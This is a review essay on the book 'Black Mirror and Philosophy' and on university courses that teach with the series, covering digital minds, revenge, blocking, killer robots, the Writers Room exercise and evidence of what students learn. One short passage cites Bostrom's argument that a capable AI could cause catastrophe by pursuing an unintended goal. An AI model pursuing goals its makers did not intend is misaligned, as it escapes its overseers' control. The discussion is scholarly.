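In *Rachel, Jack and Ashley Too*, a lonely teenager named Rachel gets a small robot, Ashley Too, from her father. It has the personality of her favourite pop singer, Ashley O, and its makers promise fans that they can be best friends with the star. In *Empathy, Emulation and Ashley Too*, Dunn (2020) asks what a robot would need for its company to feel like being with someone rather than something. He then considers the classical idea that friends help each other become more virtuous, and concludes that Ashley Too's design rules out her ever being a good friend.

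When Rachel enters a school talent contest, the robot encourages her with the singer's slogans about believing in yourself, and she falls over on stage. A good friend might have told her she wasn't ready, but a manufacturer has little reason to build a toy that disappoints its customers, even for their own good.

But Dunn's conclusion concerns this robot, and a different design might do better. In the episode, Ashley Too holds a full copy of the singer's mind, with a limiter that blocks everything except the cheerful parts. Once Rachel and her sister remove the limiter, the robot is rude, honest and brave, and looks much more like a friend. Aristotle also recognised friendships based on pleasure or usefulness, which he ranked lower but did not despise. A companion that only cheers someone up could be worth having, provided nobody mistakes it for more.

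### What do we owe to digital people?

Robert Daly, the chief programmer in *USS Callister*, steals his colleagues' DNA and uses it to make copies of them in a private video game, where he captains a starship. The copies remember the lives of the people they were copied from. Daly tortures them when they disobey, and he once threw a copy of a colleague's young son out of an airlock.

Russ Hamer and Steven Gubka examine Daly's conduct using several ethical approaches. They treat his theft of DNA as a question of his real colleagues' privacy, and discuss the copies separately. They conclude that what he does to the copies is very likely immoral, but that we can't know for certain without knowing his thoughts.

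That last qualification is hard to accept if the copies are conscious. Daly's beliefs affect how much we should blame him, since someone who sincerely thought he was playing with puppets would be less wicked than a sadist, but they don't change how much a copy suffers in the airlock. The episode also gives good evidence that Daly thinks the copies have feelings, because he controls them with threats, which work only on someone who minds what happens next.

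The companion's readings for this chapter address the separate question of whether violent games make players aggressive. Christopher Ferguson's 2015 meta-analysis found that video games had minimal effects on children's aggression. If he is right, it is hard to object to ordinary video-game violence on the ground that it makes players cruel elsewhere. But Daly's victims would have a complaint even if he treated his coworkers well.

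An essay on the website Reducing Suffering extends such concern to ordinary game characters. It argues that they differ from animals only in degree, because both are agents that arise from many simple physical operations. Anyone who cares a lot about animals should therefore care a tiny bit about the more elaborate characters, and more as these become more complex. Someone who thinks, like Gamez, that consciousness depends on particular physical materials would reject the comparison, because game characters have no neurons. If complexity is what counts, though, Daly's crew should count about as much as his colleagues. Richard Bartle, a pioneer of online game worlds, told GamesBeat that developers need an ethical system before they create self-aware, thinking characters, and he doubts that they should create them at all.

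### Revenge in Black Museum

In *Black Museum*, Rolo Haynes owns a collection of criminal technology. His main attraction is a copy of Clayton Leigh, a man executed for murder, which visitors can electrocute by pulling a lever. Each visitor takes home a keychain containing another copy of Clayton, frozen in agony. A visitor called Nish reveals that she is Clayton's daughter and that she has poisoned Haynes. She puts a copy of Haynes in her father's place and pulls the lever, which ends her father's suffering. She leaves with a keychain containing a screaming copy of Haynes.

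Gregory Bock, Jeffrey Bock and Kora Smith ask in their chapter whether we should seek revenge. The companion recommends two opposing answers. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Anger and Forgiveness* that anger is morally unjustified in most contexts, largely because it includes a wish for payback, and making the wrongdoer suffer doesn't undo the wrong. She prefers what she calls transition anger, which begins as outrage but immediately turns to preventing further wrongs. Johnson argues that revenge can be justified within limits.

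Nish's actions don't all need the same defence. Ending her father's torture is a rescue, which Nussbaum has no reason to oppose. Killing Haynes is revenge, and a defender of limited revenge might allow it. It is hard to see how that defender could also allow keeping a copy of him in pain for ever, since this is disproportionate to any crime that lasted a finite time. If copies are new individuals, the copy on the keychain has never hurt anybody.

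A Palgrave chapter on the same episode focuses less on Nish's personal ethics. It places *Black Museum* at the centre of a world shared by most episodes, where companies create and enslave digital minds with precarious rights. Haynes helped build that system, so Nish's visit is also an act of liberation, which the chapter connects with struggles against racism and capitalism. Bailey, in *A radical reckoning*, similarly values the episode as a rare screen portrayal of a Black woman holding a white man to account for racist violence.

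The best objection to the political reading is that Nish changes so little. Hyperallergic's *Black Mirror's "Black Museum" Episode Is a Revenge Fantasy* complains that the system remains unscathed, and the story supports this. Haynes sold his souvenir keychains for years, so other copies of Clayton are presumably still suffering on them across the country. A law that freed these copies would do far more good than burning down one museum. Someone acting on transition anger would look for the keychains, so Nussbaum's position is the more radical one here, even though it can sound like advice to the victim to calm down.

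### Blocking someone in the street

Besides the cookie, *White Christmas* features Z-Eyes, implants that nearly everyone has and that let one person block another. According to Sci-fi Interfaces' *Zed-Eyes*, each then sees the other as a grey, person-shaped blur and hears only a muffled voice. The blocked person can't call or message the blocker, but the blocker can still send messages and can lift the block at any time. Joe's girlfriend Beth blocks him during an argument about her pregnancy. After he confronts her, he is placed under a legal block that also covers her child, and for years he watches from a distance and sees the child only as a small grey blur.

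In their *Black Mirror and Philosophy* chapter on the episode, Cansu Canca and Laura Haaber Ihle call these blocks technological restraining orders and ask whether they are ethical. The Prindle Institute's *The Right to Block on Social Media* makes a good case for the milder blocks that already exist, on grounds of privacy and safety. Nobody has a right to broadcast their thoughts into your home, and blocking, like a restraining order, can stop unwanted contact from a harasser.

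Beth's first block is troubling because it lacks the safeguards of a restraining order. A court normally hears evidence before it makes a lasting order, and it can set a time limit, but Beth needs no evidence and can make the block permanent. The block also follows Joe everywhere, whereas someone blocked on a website can still speak to people in the street. Even so, Beth doesn't owe Joe a conversation, and requiring people to justify a block first would endanger those escaping violence.

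The hardest case to defend comes at the end of the episode, when the authorities release Matt but block him from everybody. The companion recommends Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* for this chapter, and her work explains well what he loses. Arendt thought that people show who they are by speaking and acting in front of others, and that a life without this is hardly a human life. Unlike Beth, who blocks Joe only from herself, the state blocks Matt from everyone, so he can walk through a Christmas market but can't talk to anyone there.

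### Killer robots and unintended goals

In *Metalhead*, robotic dogs hunt the last few people in a ruined landscape, and one pursues a woman called Bella after she and two friends break into a warehouse. In *Metalhead and Technophobia*, Midson and Donhauser (2020) ask how dangerous robots will be. According to The Intercept (2018), the dog was modelled on SpotMini, a four-legged robot from the engineering firm Boston Dynamics, whose videos show it doing household chores. E-International Relations' *Technological Terror, Killer Robots, and Black Mirror’s ‘Metalhead’* connects the episode with lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

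The companion pairs the chapter with two roboethics papers. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argued in 2008 that no existing system could reliably tell civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack was proportionate. Amy Michelle DeBaets explores whether robots could develop empathy through relationships with people, and whether this would let them pursue a kind of moral good.

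One could reply to Sharkey's technical point that machines improve, and that a future robot might distinguish civilians better than a frightened soldier does. His objection to letting machines decide to kill is harder to answer that way. Bella's friends die for breaking into a warehouse to fetch a box of teddy bears for a dying child. The dog might have correctly identified them as intruders, but it had no capacity to recognize that intruders like these shouldn't die. DeBaets hopes robots could acquire roughly that capacity.

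The episode never reveals who controls the dogs, if anyone does. They could be weapons that an enemy released, guards still following the orders of owners who are long dead, or machines whose behaviour nobody intended. These possibilities call for different remedies. A treaty might deal with enemy weapons, but it would do little about a system that its own makers did not understand.

*Black Mirror and Philosophy* has no chapter devoted to that last danger, and neither its chapter titles nor the companion's readings single out systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The book treats artificial intelligence mainly as copied minds, artificial companions and weapons. The robot bees in *Hated in the Nation* kill hundreds of thousands of people because a man has hacked them, and the chapter on that episode is about trial by Twitter. Lay's separate handbook chapter on the series comes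 closer by citing Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argues that a very capable machine could cause a catastrophe by pursuing a badly chosen goal, even if it does not hate people and nobody is using it to do harm.

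## How do university courses use Black Mirror, and does it work?

University teachers mostly pair a *Black Mirror* episode with a philosophical text, discuss one in a seminar as a case in the ethics of technology, or have students invent their own. Teachers and students tend to like all three approaches, but almost nobody has tested what students learn from them.

### Episodes paired with philosophical texts

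First-year students at Rice University can take FWIS 126, a writing seminar on *Black Mirror* and philosophy. *Syllabus*, an article by Bell in the winter 2026 Rice Magazine, describes a class on *White Christmas* in which Daniel Pinto Talero, a doctoral candidate, paired the episode with Searle's Chinese Room argument. The students debated whether a cookie could be conscious and what people would owe it if it suffered. They also write logical analysis papers, in which they learn to build valid arguments that aren't circular. This assignment suits the series well, because a student who has to write out the premises will notice when an episode depends on the unsupported assumption that a cookie can suffer.

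The seminar shares its name with Johnson's book, *Black Mirror and Philosophy*, though Bell mentions only the episodes and classic texts. The book does suit this kind of teaching, since it has an appendix for teachers and an online companion with opposed readings. For *Nosedive*, in which people rate every encounter out of five, Johnson pairs Anders Albrechtslund, who thinks that sharing one's life online can be empowering, with Michael Lopato, who uses Sartre to explain why online communication is unfulfilling. A student who reads both has to work out exactly what is wrong with the episode's world.

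Some pairs of readings don't work as a debate. For *Hated in the Nation*, where people vote by hashtag for someone to die, one reading argues that false accusations of rape are very rare, and the other is about whether online crowds have become torturers. These positions are compatible, since a true accusation can still lead to an excessive punishment.

Teachers also disagree about whether students should read or watch first. In a course at Stanford University, students read a research article, watch the episode, and then write 300 to 500 words before class. Phillip Rogaway, who taught a seminar on the series at the University of California, Davis, told students to watch and think before consulting anything else. Reading first gives students something to look for, but if Johnson is right that viewers can see one episode as several different things, it may also determine which of those things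 they see.

### Episodes as cases for discussion

Rogaway, a cryptographer, taught the seminar in his last term before retiring. In the course flyer, *ECS 189L*, he complained that computer scientists routinely ignore the social and political effects of their work, and asked, "Is our work improving the world or wrecking it?" Thirty students enrolled and 42 more joined the waiting list.

In the seminar described in *ECS 189* (Rogaway, 2024), students watched an episode at home and handed in notes an hour before class. They then sat in a circle while two of them led the discussion. The UC Davis schedule groups episodes by theme, with *Joan Is Awful*, *The Entire History of You* and *Arkangel* under surveillance and control. Students also watched *Rachel, Jack and Ashley Too* alongside *Living Doll*, a *Twilight Zone* episode from the 1960s. At the end of the course, groups of two or three pitched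 their own episode in about 12 minutes.

Rogaway's course had no required text, but he suggested the 2019 book as possible help for students leading a discussion. Of these teachers, only he clearly recommends the book, and none clearly requires it.

In Katie Price's *COM 597* at the University of Washington, students watched every episode together in class. This guarantees that everyone has seen the episode, but a long one can use up most of a class. The course description warns that the episodes contain graphic violence and sex. The course was project-based, with group work that carried over from week to week. On the university's Bothell campus, Wanda Gregory also showed episodes in class, and compared the series with *The Twilight Zone*. In *Making a class with a contemporary cult classic*, Sweeney says she is most interested in why people in each story ever wanted the technology. This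 question is useful because most episodes begin after everyone has adopted it.

Other teachers use the series only as an introduction. *CSCI 174* (Van Wart, 2024), the syllabus for a course on AI, ethics and society at the University of North Carolina Asheville, requires four books, including Michael Sandel's *Justice* and Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology*. Students discuss *Black Mirror* in the first week. According to the slides for that class, *Intro to AI Ethics + Black Mirror* (2024), those who have watched *Nosedive* move to one side of the room and those who have watched *Joan Is Awful* move to the other. They talk in small groups for 20 minutes and then as a class for 45. They study moral theories, including utilitarianism and Kant's, the following week, so they already have a case in mind.

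*Reflecting on the Future of Law and Technology Education* (Greenbaum, 2022) goes much further, proposing a course on the law and ethics of new technology centred on the series. Dov Greenbaum, a law professor at Reichman University in Israel, thinks teachers are losing a competition for students' attention and might as well use what already holds it. His students would work in international teams, applying an episode's legal and ethical problems to current technology. They would also watch interviews with screenwriters and with people who develop similar technologies.

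Greenbaum works through three episodes. *The Entire History of You*, in which border officials inspect people's recorded memories, leads to the law on searching laptops at the border. *USS Callister* raises the question of who owns the DNA that people leave behind. In *White Christmas*, the police get a confession from Joe's cookie, which he compares with using brain scans to get round a defendant's right to silence. Whether the police have made Joe testify against himself depends partly on whether the cookie is Joe or somebody else, which makes this a good question for a law class.

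However, Greenbaum may be trying to get too much out of each episode. From *White Christmas* alone he also draws cyberstalking, fake news, copyright, clinical trials and the European right to be forgotten. A class that covered all of these would have little time to do more than define them.

Casey Fiesler, who teaches technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, has her students watch *Be Right Back* and then write regulations for a world where companies can make robots of the dead. She describes the exercise in How We Get To Next's *Black Mirror, Light Mirror*. She tests the students' rules with awkward cases. In one, a divorced man wants a robot of his dead child and the child's mother objects. In others, the students have to decide whether a robot can have custody of a child or hold a copyright. By the end of the first class that tried this, the students had drafted fairly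 complex rules, including terms of service for the robot company.

### The Black Mirror Writers Room

Fiesler's better-known exercise has students write an episode instead of watching one. She published slides for it, and other teachers have used them in schools, universities and conference workshops. It usually goes like this:

1. The teacher compares some episodes with recent controversies, for students who don't know the series. Small groups then choose a technology or a problem, such as algorithmic bias or online harassment.
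2. Each group imagines where the technology could go next. Fiesler advises going only a step beyond what exists.
3. The group asks what harm could follow, and whose story would show it best.
4. The students write a short blurb for the episode, on a slide that looks like a Netflix listing.
5. The groups present their episodes and discuss a "Light Mirror", meaning how people could prevent the harm.

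One class imagined software that detects illness from people's social media posts and sends them medicine. That seemed helpful, so the class redesigned it solely to maximize profit. In the new version, the software uses how depressed someone seems to predict whether they are more likely to buy antidepressants or heroin.

Robin Brewer's students at the University of Michigan did the exercise in a course on accessibility, after reading about AI in hiring. In their episode, an autistic applicant who doesn't make eye contact does badly with an AI interviewer, which then effectively shuts the applicant out of every future job. The story goes only slightly beyond the present, but the harm is much greater, because an applicant rejected by one biased interviewer can normally try elsewhere, and here every employer relies on the same verdict. In a Light Mirror discussion, students might consider banning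 eye contact as a criterion or stopping employers from sharing rejections.

Fiesler pushes students to say what the people building a system could do, because she finds "there should be a law" too easy an answer. She also asks for plots in which technology makes life better, though she admits these tend to be less compelling.

USC's *EIS 370 Syllabus* describes a similar assignment, in which pairs of students plot an episode about AI. The Mozilla Foundation's *Black Mirror Writers Room* page offers the exercise to computing teachers. Johnson found it too late for his book but recommends it in the online companion.

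### What teachers say about the exercise

For *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination* (2022), Klassen and Fiesler interviewed 12 university teachers about using the exercise. Fiesler's slides linked to a public document where teachers could record that they had used it. Klassen and Fiesler contacted people who had signed this document or written publicly about the exercise, and also advertised the study on social media. Two of the twelve had devised similar exercises independently. The interviews covered how the teachers ran the exercise, how students seemed to respond, and what went wrong.

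Teachers most often commented that students enjoyed the exercise. Neil Ernst of the University of Victoria said that engineering students found their compulsory ethics class dry and that the exercise was a different way into the subject. Several teachers ran it in the middle or at the end of a course, when students could draw on what they had read. It also helped teachers with a technical background. One machine learning instructor, who was happy to explain algorithms but didn't feel entitled to lecture about ethics, could have students work through the problems themselves.

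But Annuska Zolyomi, another teacher of a technical course, wanted a primer on the ethics of technology before running the exercise again. A teacher using the Writers Room doesn't have to lecture, but someone still has to know enough to respond when a group's story is confused.

The exercise also depends on students' backgrounds. Those who haven't seen *Black Mirror* need more explanation, and one teacher thought the series had been more culturally relevant five years earlier. Ernst worried about asking students to imagine secret police using facial recognition when some of them might come from places where this already happens. The exercise could distress these students, and the class would be treating their experience as fiction.

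Morgan Ames of the University of California, Berkeley, raised what is probably the most serious problem. When she worked as a designer, she saw that people told to imagine a user almost always imagined a middle-class white one. Speculation can therefore strengthen stereotypes unless the teacher prompts students carefully. Klassen and Fiesler found some support for this in the stories teachers described. Class inequality came up often and gender sometimes, but none of the specific examples involved race, and most of the teachers had few students of colour. If students think only of people like themselves, they are likely to do badly at the third step of the exercise, which asks who could suffer.

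Some teachers also wanted more discussion afterwards. The machine learning instructor regretted not doing more, especially because many of the students' scenarios were close to existing technology.

These interviews are a good source of advice on running the exercise, but they can't show how well it works in general. All twelve teachers had chosen to use it or had invented something like it, and a teacher who tried it once and gave up would have had little reason to volunteer. Fiesler was also studying her own exercise. More importantly, the researchers didn't interview students or measure learning, so a teacher's report that students had become more aware of the effects of technology was only an impression. Klassen and Fiesler themselves write that it may be "a stretch" to expect one session to affect students deeply or permanently.

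### Have students learned anything?

The most impressive numbers come from a study that used a *Black Mirror* scenario but was not testing the scenario itself. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) divided 45 science and engineering undergraduates into groups of three. Each group joined an online discussion with three AI participants and an AI facilitator. The students played engineers designing a lens that records memories, a device from the series. They listed the people it might affect, wrote imaginary reviews from those people's points of view, and then discussed problems and solutions.

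The students rated their own awareness of ethical issues and their ability to reason about consequences before and after the session. Both ratings rose, with effect sizes of 1.43 and 1.28; researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. There was no comparison group, so the gains could have come from the scenario, the role play, the other students or the AI participants, whom the students rated below their human classmates.

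The measure is also weak. One item asked whether students were aware that product design can unintentionally disadvantage certain groups. Students who have just spent an hour listing such groups will agree more strongly, but may be no better at noticing the problem at work two years later.

Shoshana B (2025), writing on the blog OnFiction, summarises a 2021 experiment by Black and Barnes in which 221 participants watched either science fiction or realistic television. The researchers found no evidence that the two had different effects on creativity or moral imagination. More engaged viewers scored higher afterwards in the science fiction group, but not in the other group. This might mean that science fiction helps people who get absorbed in it, but imaginative people may also be more easily absorbed. Watching a programme is a much smaller intervention than taking a course, so although the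 result is a reason not to expect much from the episodes alone, it is not evidence against the seminars.

The evidence from actual courses is mainly student opinion. *Experience Report* (Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes teaching computing ethics with science fiction stories at six North American universities. At the University of Illinois Chicago, about three quarters of students reported more empathy or compassion in their final reflections or course evaluations. Some complained that the course was too much like an English class, and at Simmons University in Boston some wanted a system that would tell them what was right. The paper reports no before-and-after tests. The courses also used short stories instead of *Black Mirror*, and reading a story slowly and discussing it line by line may work differently from watching an hour of television.

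For *Applying Science Fiction to Course Design*, a master's thesis at Aalto University in Finland, Ma (2019) had volunteers from an introductory AI course watch *Hated in the Nation* and then answer a questionnaire. Ma concluded that the episode made learning more interesting and encouraged critical thinking. The episode also took 90 minutes, exaggerated what AI can do and explained little about how AI works. Because the students had volunteered and answered questions only after watching, the thesis is better evidence that some students like learning this way than that they learn more.

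The exaggeration could do some harm. Ma describes an earlier study by Barnett and colleagues, in which students spent eight weeks on astronomy and earth science and then watched *The Core*, a disaster film about a journey to the centre of the earth. When the researchers later asked about the earth's structure, most students referred to the film, even though it was sometimes wrong. Students who watch *Black Mirror* might likewise remember the robot bees better than the lecture on what AI can do.

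No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared students who took a *Black Mirror* course or the Writers Room with similar students who studied the same issues in another way. A fair comparison would give both groups an unfamiliar case some months later, and the person marking the answers wouldn't know which group each student was in. *Ethics of Justice and Ethics of Care* (2026) uses speculative fiction written with generative AI to assess students' ethical reasoning instead of asking them to rate themselves, which is a step towards a better measure.

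### Do dystopian stories teach pessimism?

A course made up of stories that end badly could leave students thinking that technology always turns out badly. Andrea Grover, one of the teachers Klassen and Fiesler interviewed, wanted more positivity in the exercise. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab told all her new graduate students to watch every episode. But in The Outline's *MIT students are being scared straight with episodes of ‘Black Mirror’*, she also said that criticism alone changes nothing and that "we need optimists".

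Some pessimism may be a useful correction. Brewer pointed out that computing courses often present technology as the solution to a problem, so many students arrive biased in its favor. It would be worse if they concluded that nothing can be done, and the Light Mirror is a good response because it makes them look for something to do. Rogaway similarly spent part of a class on whether computer science students can prevent a *Black Mirror* future, and the schedule for *CSCI 174* (2024) ends with a session called "Critical Hope & Possibility".

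The reply works only if the class reaches the Light Mirror, which comes last, when time is short. Some teachers wanted more discussion afterwards, which suggests that this part is easy to skimp on. The reply may also be too optimistic about design. If Brooker is right that the underlying problem is human, a safer device may only change how the same weakness shows itself.

The Light Mirror also does little to stop students from overestimating how likely a disaster is, which is a different kind of pessimism. Students who ask how to prevent a harm have usually accepted that it is coming, and they have just spent the class imagining it in vivid detail. Gregory's question about why anyone wanted the technology would help, because it makes students consider the benefits too. A teacher could also ask each group how likely its episode is and what evidence would change its mind. For the AI interviewer,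 students could look up how many employers already use one.
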